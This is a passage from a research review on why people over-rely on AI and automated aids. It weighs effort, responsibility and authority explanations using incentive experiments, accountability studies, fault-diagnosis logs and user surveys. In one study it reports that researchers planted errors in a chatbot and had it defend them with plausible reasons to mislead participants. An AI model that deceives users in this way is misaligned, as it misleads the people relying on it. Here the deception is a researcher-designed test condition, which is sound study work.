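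Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have doubted their own judgement or let the AI share the responsibility. The bonus rules are another possible reason. The smaller bonus shrank if accuracy fell below 75% and disappeared at 60%, while the larger one shrank below 90% and disappeared at 75%. Each image was worth 2.5 percentage points, so someone getting 70% right could gain 25 pence from one more right answer in the low-stakes group but nothing in the high-stakes group. This can't be the whole explanation, because the high-stakes group did spend longer on the images.

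Johnson's abstract says that participants deferred more to wrong advice as they took longer, but the published estimates suggest something milder. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer was associated with about three times the odds of keeping a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. In the high-stakes group, the odds hardly changed with time (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1), so the extra time seems to have been useless rather than harmful. That would happen if people couldn't tell which diagnosis was right. The groups had only 24 and 28 people, so even this is uncertain.

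### Paying people to work out the answer themselves

A bonus for accuracy pays people just as much for copying a right answer as for working it out. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that this makes some overreliance rational. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer when

*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*),

where *P*_AI and *P*_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, *λ* is the effort of solving the problem, *γ* is the reward for a right answer and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one. If a right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and solving the problem takes 1 penny's worth of effort, it makes sense to accept advice from an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than oneself. An extra payment of *λ*/*P*_H for each right answer that people work out themselves would remove the distortion.

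The researchers tested such payments with 180 people who classified distorted photographs. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had solved the problem themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence if they had solved it themselves on a photograph where the AI had little confidence. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved overall performance. The bonus offered on every photograph led people to chase the extra money, which made them less accurate.

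This result supports the effort account, since people relied less on the AI when the payment made up for the work of solving the problem. It is weaker evidence about deference, because someone who thought the AI was the better judge could still have solved the problem for the money.

### Why the reward results disagree

The table compares the experiments that paid for accuracy, including the maze experiment with two levels of bonus.

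| Experiment | Reward | Effect on people without AI | Effect on reliance on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mazes | 50 cents instead of 1 cent per maze | Not tested | Fell |
| Shaw and Nave | 20 cents per puzzle, a lottery and feedback | Accuracy rose from 42% to 64% | Fell |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents gained or lost per question | Accuracy rose in one experiment out of three | Fewer requests for advice, slightly more right answers |
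| *Human-AI Complementarity* | A bonus for accuracy | Accuracy rose from 61% to 67% on the AI's errors | No clear change |
| Beck and colleagues | £0.75 for the top 10% | Not tested | No clear change |
| Johnson | Up to £4.50 instead of £1.50, with a more serious disease | No improvement | Rose |

The size of the bonus explains some of the differences between these results. The reward in the emissions task was tiny and had no effect, while the much larger one in the mazes reduced overreliance. But Johnson offered the most money in total and found the opposite. Feedback may help explain why the reward worked so well in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but rewards can work without it, since the maze workers got no feedback in the main trials.

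People's ability to find the errors explains more. The rule multiplies *L* by *d*, so a bonus is worth little to someone who can't spot mistakes. Holstein and colleagues cite similar research on paid online work, which found that performance pay improved quality only on tasks where extra effort helped.

The results for people without AI roughly fit this explanation. Overreliance fell on the puzzles, where the reward and feedback greatly improved unaided performance, and rose on the X-rays, where higher stakes did not improve unaided performance. *Human-AI Complementarity* is the exception, because its unaided raters did improve. The AI's reasoning may have convinced assisted raters that an error was unlikely, and so given them less reason to check for the bonus.

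These experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether ability limits the effect of rewards, but the emissions task could be used to test this directly. Its errors ranged from changed digits, which most workers could catch, to misapplied reporting rules, which most could not. If ability is the limit, a larger bonus for each table should help workers catch more of the changed digits but hardly any more of the misapplied rules.

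## Accountability and deference to the machine

Employers rarely pay people for each AI error they catch, and more often hold someone accountable for the outcome. If that person then accepts fewer wrong suggestions, both the effort account and the responsibility account could explain the change, so distinguishing them depends on what else the experimenters varied or measured.

### Accountable students and pilots

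Research on accountability and automation bias began in flight simulators. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These people also checked the automated aid more and made better decisions, according to *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023).

Telling professionals that they would be held accountable had less effect. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and it doesn't show that the feeling prevented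 the errors, since a careful pilot may both feel accountable and fly well. Professional pilots also already answer for every flight, so an experimenter's announcement may have added little to their sense of accountability.

Accountability may matter more when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. The rule for when to check predicts this pattern. If accountability adds a fixed amount to the loss from an error, it raises the value of a check twice as much when the aid is wrong 40% of the time as when it is wrong 20% of the time. However, any extra care would also remove more errors where there were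 more to find.

### Two people watching the same aid

People can share responsibility with each other as well as with a machine. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, compared students working alone with students working in pairs, in an experiment that Skitka's NASA report describes in detail. The 48 students flying alone and the 48 pairs did the same flight task as in the study of students with and without an aid. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons, and the co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

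On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Pairs did not differ significantly from people working alone on either measure.

Two watchful people should have done much better than one. Someone who misses 1.85 of six events misses 31% of them. If a second person were equally attentive and made mistakes independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. For wrong directives, the same calculation gives about 1.8 errors instead of 3.25. The published spreads suggest that the experiment was large enough to detect improvements of this size, but perhaps not smaller ones.

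Social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone, could explain why the second person helped so little. But the co-pilots also had sums to do, and they couldn't act on what they noticed without persuading the pilot. A better test of whether responsibility matters would keep the two-person crew and both jobs the same, and tell only some co-pilots that they alone would be held responsible for missed events.

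The experiment also tested three kinds of training. Some participants were taught that they could verify the aid's directives, and others that they must. A third group was also taught about the errors people tend to make with automated aids. This group followed 2.59 wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 for those told they could verify and 3.31 for those told they must. The lesson about errors did not reduce the number of missed events. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive did not reduce the number of missed events or wrong directives followed.

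### A notice about responsibility in hiring

Kupfer and colleagues found something similar in a more modern task. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played recruiters choosing five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. An AI dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

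A control group read only about how the dashboard worked. Another group also read that similar systems made errors and that participants should check the relevant information. The responsibility group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

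| Instruction | Said they checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | Detailed pages opened, first job | Right applicants chosen, first job | Right applicants chosen, second job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.64 | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 2.70 | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Responsibility | 3.50 | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The responsibility notice led people to report feeling more responsible, but it did not significantly increase checking or improve their choices. The warning about errors led people to open more of the detailed pages, but it did not improve their choices either.

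This is only weak evidence against the responsibility account, even though the responsibility group reported feeling more responsible and behaved much like the others. The rating is a poor measure of how responsible people felt. Participants rated whether they had checked the dashboard because the data protection law made them feel responsible, but only the responsibility group had read about the law, so their higher score may show only that they remembered the notice. The study could also have missed a real change in checking, since the 95% confidence interval for the notice's effect on the number of detailed pages runs from about four fewer to eight more. Accuracy had little room to improve because more than four out of five choices were already right in every group.

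Kupfer and colleagues suggest that holding people accountable for how they decide works better than holding them accountable for the outcome. That is hard to reconcile with their own notice, which told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. They suggest more convincingly that even the control group may have felt responsible, because people in experiments expect to be evaluated.

### Physicians and four rules about responsibility

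Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, came closer to varying only who was accountable for the result. They gave 96 licensed physicians in China ten written cases. The physicians recorded a diagnosis and their confidence, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They could revise their answer if the advice differed from it.

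The physicians were split evenly into four groups. One group read no special rule about responsibility. The second read that the physician carried full responsibility, the third that responsibility was shared equally, and the fourth that it was "dynamic", meaning a reminder about accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Rule | Right final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
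|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 4 points |

Physicians who shared responsibility equally were 10 points less accurate than those who held all of it, as the responsibility account would predict. The evidence is weak, because this was one of six comparisons between the groups and only just reached significance (*p* = 0.047), while the difference from the group with no rule was not significant (*p* = 0.07). The gap between confidence and accuracy is a clearer result. Physicians under the equal rule were about 88% confident on average but got half of the cases right, which probably reflects overconfidence.

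Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, and they acknowledge that diffusion of responsibility is only a plausible explanation. They also did not separate the cases in which GPT-5.2 was right from those in which it was wrong, so the extra mistakes under the equal rule could have come from accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice.

The success of the dynamic rule is even harder to attribute to responsibility. A reminder at the moment of disagreement is also a form of cognitive forcing, and a reminder to look at the case again, without any mention of accountability, might have worked just as well. Physicians under the equal and dynamic rules revised their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the other two groups. Since the groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, the dynamic group probably did better because it changed fewer correct diagnoses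 and more wrong ones.

Full responsibility may have made no difference because physicians already assume they have it. In interviews and focus groups for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025), most British participants agreed that clinicians should ultimately bear responsibility for what happens to patients. If so, a rule that makes physicians responsible is a weak test of how they would act if they believed otherwise.

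### Separating blame from effort

Some simple algebra shows why a fall in errors can't identify the cause. Suppose that an error costs a person *m* directly, for instance in lost pay, and also brings blame worth *B*. The person expects to carry a share *s* of the blame, and the machine or its supplier carries the rest. The person's loss from an error is then

*L* = *m* + *sB*.

In the first worked example of the rule for when to check, an error cost 50 cents, and a check saved 9 cents on average for 5 cents' worth of effort. If 10 of the 50 cents are a direct loss (*m*) and 40 are blame (*B*), someone who expects to carry all the blame should check. For someone who expects the machine to carry three-quarters of the blame, an error costs only 20 cents. A check then saves 3.6 cents on average, which is less than the effort is worth, so the person skips it. The two accounts explain different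 parts of the same decision. A feeling of shared responsibility makes an error seem less costly, and checking then no longer seems worth the effort.

The accounts come apart when the evidence is already in front of the person and checking costs nothing. Suppose that either the machine or the person's own answer is right. A mistake made by following the machine brings blame *B*_F, and a mistake made by overruling it brings blame *B*_O. Someone who thinks the machine is wrong with probability *p* expects less blame for following it whenever

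*p* < *B*_O/(*B*_F + *B*_O).

If wrongly following the machine and wrongly overruling it bring equal blame, people follow it only when it seems more likely to be right than wrong. If wrongly overruling it brings three times as much blame, they follow it unless they are more than 75% sure it is wrong. This rule doesn't include the effort of checking. An experimenter could therefore show everyone the same evidence, let them correct the machine with a single click, and vary only which mistake they will have to defend. If people followed the machine more when they had to defend overruling it, the effort of checking could not be the reason.

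The experimenter should also record how long participants spend on the evidence and ask how responsible they feel, in a question that mentions neither checking nor the rule they have read. If accountability reduced errors without any extra checking, then without accountability people probably notice the contrary evidence but follow the machine anyway. If errors fell only among participants who spent longer checking, either effort or responsibility could explain the result.

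Clinicians disagree about which mistake would bring more blame. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (2026) argues that worries about defending a decision may make psychiatrists defer more to an AI, even though they remain legally liable. By contrast, clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) said they were less willing to rely on AI because they did not know who would be liable if its advice harmed a patient. Both reactions fit the rule above, since unclear responsibility can make people rely on AI more or less, depending on which choice they think they could defend.

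### Conflicting evidence printed on the page

Authority is easier to test than responsibility because an experimenter can make the contrary evidence obvious. Three studies in Skitka's NASA report did this with written scenarios.

In one experiment, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the first engine was normal and the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions, which differed in how often the computer and the gauges were right (50%, 80% or 90% of the time) and whether an airport was near or far.

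The students showed almost no preference for the computer, which they should have favoured if people rank a machine's judgement above other evidence. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Two similar studies, about a car that might be overheating and a nuclear reactor that might need an emergency shutdown, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. In the plane scenario, most students chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that people in the flight simulator had followed wrong directives because they failed to look at their gauges, not because they looked and then discounted what they saw.

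Skitka also noticed that the scores in the plane scenario clustered around −0.33 and 0.33, and took this as a sign that some students consistently preferred one source. But students who always followed the better evidence, and let a preference decide only the ties, could produce the same clusters without making worse choices. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 versions, the computer was more reliable in another six, and the gauges were more reliable in the remaining six. A student who always chose the more reliable source and settled every tie in the computer's favour would follow the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, for a score of (12 − 6)/18 = 0.33.

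Some of the errors in the simulator that looked like deference to the aid may have come from a preference for action. In the other two scenarios of the reactor study, students seem to have preferred doing something to doing nothing, whichever source suggested it. They followed the computer in 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown and the gauges showed no problem, and they followed the gauges in 69% when the roles were reversed. In the simulator, the aid's wrong directives always called for action, while the gauges usually implied that none was needed.

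In the simulator study that compared flying with and without the aid, 94% of the aid's directives were right. Students guessed that only about 82% were, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones.

However, these scenarios are a mild test of authority. Stating each source's reliability as a percentage encourages people to compare two numbers, and choosing an engine on paper has no consequences. The gauges are also machines, so a student who trusts a gauge over a computer hasn't had to trust their own eyes or judgement over a machine.

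### The robot in the smoke

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known example of people following a machine despite what they had seen. A robot first guided each participant in an ordinary task, so that participants could see how well it worked. The researchers then filled the building with artificial smoke, set off the fire alarm and watched whether participants followed the robot's directions. All 26 did, although half had just seen it guide them badly.

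The researchers think participants saw the robot as an authority figure, according to CBS News. In simulations without an emergency, people had been less willing to trust a faulty robot. Stress may therefore have increased the robot's authority, but the explanation could also be effort, if stress made it harder to look for another way out.

Following the robot may also have been reasonable, since a robot built for evacuations might direct people to a nearer exit. A poor route to a meeting room doesn't prove that its directions to a fire exit are wrong. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette and colleagues suggested that participants may also have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

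The strongest evidence of deference comes from follow-up tests in which the robot made mistakes during the emergency itself. This was the only method the researchers found that stopped people from following the robot, but some still went where it pointed, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. This was obviously a bad way out of a fire, so reasonable trust is a poor explanation. These people may also have been confused or wanted to do what the experimenters seemed to want.

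None of these tests compared the robot with a human guide or a plain arrow on the wall. If people would have followed a mistaken fire warden just as readily, they would have been responding mostly to the emergency or the experiment rather than to the machine. A comparison would need a warden who had given the same bad directions a few minutes earlier.

### Radiologists who followed and dispatchers who didn't

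Radiologists also have the evidence in front of them, though reading it takes skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

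| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops overstate the harm from wrong advice, because correct advice probably raised the figures in the middle column. But even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of their ratings right when the AI was wrong, though the image was on the screen in front of them.

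Part of this was reasonable trust that the experimenters had deliberately created. Someone who starts with no opinion about an AI and sees it get ten cases out of ten right should expect it to be wrong about one time in 12. If this person would be right 80% of the time alone, and their errors are independent of the AI's, the AI is almost three times as likely to be right when the two disagree. Deferring to the AI on its first few errors would be sensible, but it becomes harder to defend as the errors add up. The very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong advice more often, as they should have, because they had better evidence of their own.

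Professionals can also give a machine too little weight. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) discusses an AI that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it had recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers, and faster. But in a randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't. The dispatchers who received the alerts seem to have largely ignored them.

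Hildt says nobody has studied why the dispatchers didn't rely on the AI's alerts, but the AI gave no reasons for them and raised many false alarms. A dispatcher who acted on a false alarm could send away an ambulance that someone else urgently needed. The radiologists had watched their AI get ten cases right in a row, while the dispatchers' AI often seemed wrong. If that difference explains their behaviour, people were responding to the AI's record and did not defer to it just because it was a machine.

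## Logs and surveys of what people check

Some researchers record what people do before they answer, such as which gauges they open or how long they spend reading, because a final answer doesn't show whether someone who accepted a wrong suggestion looked at the evidence against it. Others ask people whether they check what an AI tells them, and most people say they do.

### What a log can separate

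Logs are most useful when the screen hides the evidence until someone asks for it. If a gauge stays blank until a person clicks on it, someone who never clicked can't have seen the reading. But people can click on a gauge and pay no attention to it. Researchers can partly check for this by asking them afterwards what the gauge showed.

| Contrary evidence | What the person remembers | Most natural explanation for following the machine |
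|---|---|---|
| Never opened | – | Checking didn't seem worth the effort |
| Opened | Reports it wrongly or not at all | The person looked without taking it in |
| Opened | Reports it correctly | The person deferred to the machine or wanted it to share responsibility |

People who are sure the AI is right have little reason to open the evidence, so leaving it unopened doesn't prove that they were avoiding effort.

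### Fault diagnosis on a simulated spacecraft

The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin ran a series of experiments in which engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, such as an oxygen valve, an automated aid gave a diagnosis. Students could check it by clicking on hidden tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, then had it give a run of correct diagnoses before a wrong one.

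In one of these experiments, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 21% of participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that these participants had generally not checked the aid's diagnoses properly, and that few people who had checked everything followed the wrong diagnosis.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found more overreliance but a similar link with checking. While the aid was right, their 23 participants opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89%, while those who followed it had opened 49%.

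The two experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012 are harder to explain by a lack of checking.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened everything they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 (74%) | About a fifth |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 (43%) | 11 of 18 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 5 of 11 |

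In the first of the 2012 experiments, people with the aid opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed while the aid was right. Almost half still followed its wrong diagnosis, but only one of 14 people working without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault. People who caught the error had not opened significantly more of the necessary readings than people who missed it.

This is consistent with the earlier results. Bahner and colleagues' participants skipped many readings, which could explain most of their errors. When nearly all participants open nearly all the readings, the remaining errors must mostly have another cause. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier experiment counted all the relevant readings, while the 2012 figure covers only those needed to confirm the diagnosis.

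People skipped little, but they skipped more when checking took more work, which fits the effort account. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough to confirm a diagnosis, and 93.1% when they needed three or four. For the hardest faults, which they could confirm only by also adjusting the system and watching the result, they completed 91.1% of the steps.

### Deferring, or looking without taking it in

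In the first of the 2012 experiments, eleven people opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues think most of them never took in what they had opened. If so, most of them are not the clear cases of deference that the authority account predicts, although they look like it.

The time people spent on each reading supports this. While the aid was right, people who would later catch its error spent about as long as people who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, only the people who caught the error slowed down. The others would presumably have slowed down too if they had noticed the contradiction and were deciding whether to believe the computer.

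The second experiment tested the idea by stopping the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked which readings the person had opened and what they had shown. According to Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same experiment, participants had all passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults without the aid, so inability is an unlikely explanation for their errors. Eleven of the 88 followed the wrong diagnosis:

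- Six had not opened everything they needed.
- Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had opened everything and reported it correctly, but could give no clear reason for following the aid.

That leaves one clear case of deference, though the recall test may have missed others. Three of the four people who remembered wrongly said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. A normal flow would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. They may have clicked without reading the number, misread it because of the diagnosis, or read it correctly and later remembered it in a way that matched their decision.

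Manzey and colleagues doubt that people misread the evidence to fit the diagnosis, because the readings contradicted it so plainly. But a recall test given after the decision can't rule out such misreading. All but four of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis recalled every necessary reading. Those 77 are not an ideal comparison, though, because a reading that has just revealed an error is easy to remember.

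Asking people to type in each reading before they answered would be a better test, because anyone who typed the right number and still followed the aid would at least have read it. But the typing would also be a form of cognitive forcing, and might prevent some of the errors the researchers wanted to study.

People can save effort even when they look at the evidence, if they don't take it in, because clicking on a gauge is easier than comparing its reading with the diagnosis. People told to check can click and skip the comparison. In the rule for when to check, they spend part of the effort a check takes (*c*) but have little chance of finding the error (*d*).

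Eye tracking has the same limitation, because it shows where people look but not whether they take in what they see. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) in which pilots in a simulator looked at the display showing their flight management system's mode and still made mistakes about the mode.

### What one mistake by the aid changes

Half the participants in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Two of these 44 people followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. This fits the effort account, because an early mistake should raise a person's estimate of the chance of another (*q* in the rule).

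But people's stated trust in the aid was a poor guide to how much they checked. In the longer sessions, trust fell sharply after the early mistake and slowly recovered as the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses, but checking did not decline as trust returned. People who had seen the early mistake opened an average of 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not.

People can also learn very specific lessons from an aid's failures. During training, some of Bahner and colleagues' participants had an aid that failed to announce two faults. They later checked the gauges more often when no alarm was showing, and 18% of them missed the next unannounced fault, compared with 80% of the others. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did, and were just as likely to follow the wrong one. They seem to have estimated separately how often the alarm and the diagnoses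 would fail.

### Checking prescriptions

Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found a similar pattern when medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated computer system that sometimes gave safety alerts. Students could look up the drugs in a reference, and the log showed how much of their time they spent viewing it.

Students spent a smaller share of their time on the reference when they had alerts. When the alerts were wrong, less viewing of the reference was associated with more omission errors (missing unflagged dangers) and more commission errors (acting on false alerts). *Reduced verification of medication alerts increases prescribing errors*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), adds that students consulted references less even when the alerts were wrong.

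The drop in checking shows that alerts partly replaced the students' own search, but not how many of the errors the reduced checking caused, since careful students may look up more drugs and also make fewer mistakes for other reasons.

In earlier analyses of the same experiment, Lyell and colleagues found that neither more complex prescriptions nor interruptions made students more prone to automation bias, even though a heavier workload could make checking harder. Students who made omission errors showed a lower mental load than those who avoided them, which suggests that they put in too little effort, not that the task overwhelmed them. However, checking is itself work, so their load may have been lower because they checked less.

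Doing several tasks at once may have a different effect from doing one harder task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that people become complacent about automation when their other tasks compete with it for attention.

### Copying, scrolling and hesitating with a chatbot

A chatbot's answer is usually visible all at once, so no click shows that someone has read a particular sentence. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for indirect signs. They used a browser extension to record the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people, recruited from two universities, who worked with a chatbot that gave some wrong answers.

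Participants summarised a 700-word scientific article, planned a trip to Copenhagen and ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon or in a desert. The researchers planted 11 errors in the chatbot's account of the article and 20 in its travel advice, and gave it a wrong ranking of the survival items. For the article and the trip, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in a person's answer. For the survival items, they compared each person's rankings with and without the chatbot.

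They then cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and looked for groups that came mostly from people with high overreliance or mostly from people with low overreliance.

| Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
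| Survival items | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked the items on their own |
| Article | Scrolled through the page and pasted long passages at the end | Clicked on particular places and edited them |

In the article and trip tasks, people with low overreliance also tended to read the task page before they did anything else. This may be the most useful finding, because reading first doesn't affect the score as directly as copying does. The finding about copying is partly circular, since someone who pastes a paragraph containing three errors has put three errors into their answer. But people who read first may also have known more about the subject or cared more about the result, so the habit itself may not have protected them.

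Some of the patterns come from very few people. For example, the habit of returning to the chatbot for each survival item came from a group of seven. None of the patterns directly records an act of checking, such as opening a search engine and looking up a price. They suggest which people were working carefully, but not which people had seen the evidence against the chatbot.

In the ranking task, nine people showed the pattern closest to deference. They paused for a long time on the task page, then typed and deleted text in the chatbot's window, and ended up overrelying heavily on the chatbot. Liu and colleagues think these people had doubts at first and then decided to trust it. But they may have only been working out how to word their questions.

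People who questioned the chatbot were unlikely to learn much, because the researchers had instructed it to defend its errors with plausible reasons. One person who overrelied heavily on the chatbot described discussing "controversial points" with it before using its list. Laziness is a poor explanation for that person's overreliance, since the discussion took some effort. The person may have found the chatbot's arguments convincing rather than deferred to it because it was a machine.

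### How many people say they check

Surveys cover far more people and more ordinary uses of AI. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI results at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. A quarter said they compared the results with other sources.

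In *Alignment Debt* (2025), Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. An even higher share, 84.6%, said they cross-checked AI answers, most often with Google. The researchers recruited participants through social media and professional networks. Almost all were under 35 and most had a university-level education, so they don't represent either country as a whole.

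These figures are hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment, in which most people never opened a link. Part of the difference may be real, since people have more reason to check an answer for their job than one about the population of Brazil. But people who check "at least sometimes" may check very little. If 75% of people checked one answer in five and caught every error in those answers, while everyone else checked nothing, 85% of errors would still get through.

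People also mean different things by checking. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) asked scientists who write code, most of them at American universities, to describe one recent task in which they had used AI and how they had judged the result. Of the 506 accounts detailed enough to classify, 53% mentioned running the code, 19% reading it, 3% automated tests, and 2% asking another person to review the work.

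In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, the only check the scientists mentioned was running the code. Running code is a good way to find out whether it crashes, but a weaker test of whether a statistical analysis is correct, because a wrong formula can run without errors. The scientists may have done more than they wrote down, so these figures are best read as the checks that came to mind when they were asked.

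The scientists' confidence in their judgement of the output was not reliably linked to how they had checked it, and was unrelated to how many methods they mentioned (*r* = 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (*r* = 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (*r* = 0.30). Someone who feels sure that the code is right may therefore have checked it no more thoroughly than someone who has doubts.

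O'Brien and colleagues adapted their questions from a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues. In that survey, people with more confidence in an AI tool said they scrutinized its output less, while people with more confidence in themselves said they scrutinized it more. The workers also said that a lack of time limited how critically they could think.

### Why people say they skip it

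Many of the reasons people gave for not checking fit the rule for when to check. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant things, so an error would do them little harm (a small *L*). Others said checking took too long (a high *c*). One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Others had checked at first and stopped once they came to trust the answers (a low *q*).

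The scientists gave similar reasons. One told O'Brien and colleagues about reading less of the code as it became longer and more complicated, and increasingly just running it to see what happened. Longer code takes more effort to read but no more effort to run.

Most of these reasons fit more than one account, however. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents trusted AI "because it has access to the entire internet". This person may think errors are too rare to be worth looking for, or may side with the AI even when a source contradicts it, as the authority account predicts. It is unclear which, because the survey didn't show respondents a contradiction. Similarly, a respondent who always checked "as I am responsible for the results" could be describing the consequences of a mistake or a feeling of ownership.

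About 11% of those who answered Kelley and colleagues' question said they checked when a result seemed suspicious or contradicted what they knew. The researchers point out that checking only in these cases fails when errors are hard to spot. People who check this way also can't report the times when they should have been suspicious but weren't.

The way a survey asks about checking can also obscure people's reasons. Oyemike and colleagues counted people as not checking if the only option they chose was that they found the AI's answers satisfactory, so the survey doesn't show how many of them would have checked if it had been quicker or cheaper. People who complained of slow loading or weak internet signals were less likely to say they checked (81% compared with 87%), as the effort account predicts, but the difference was not significant. People who complained of wrong answers, misinformation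 or missing sources were more likely to say they checked (91.5% compared with 80.8%). They may have checked because they expected errors, or they may have found the errors by checking.

Even honest survey answers can mislead. In Manzey and colleagues' two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it, so they could truthfully have said in a survey that they had checked.
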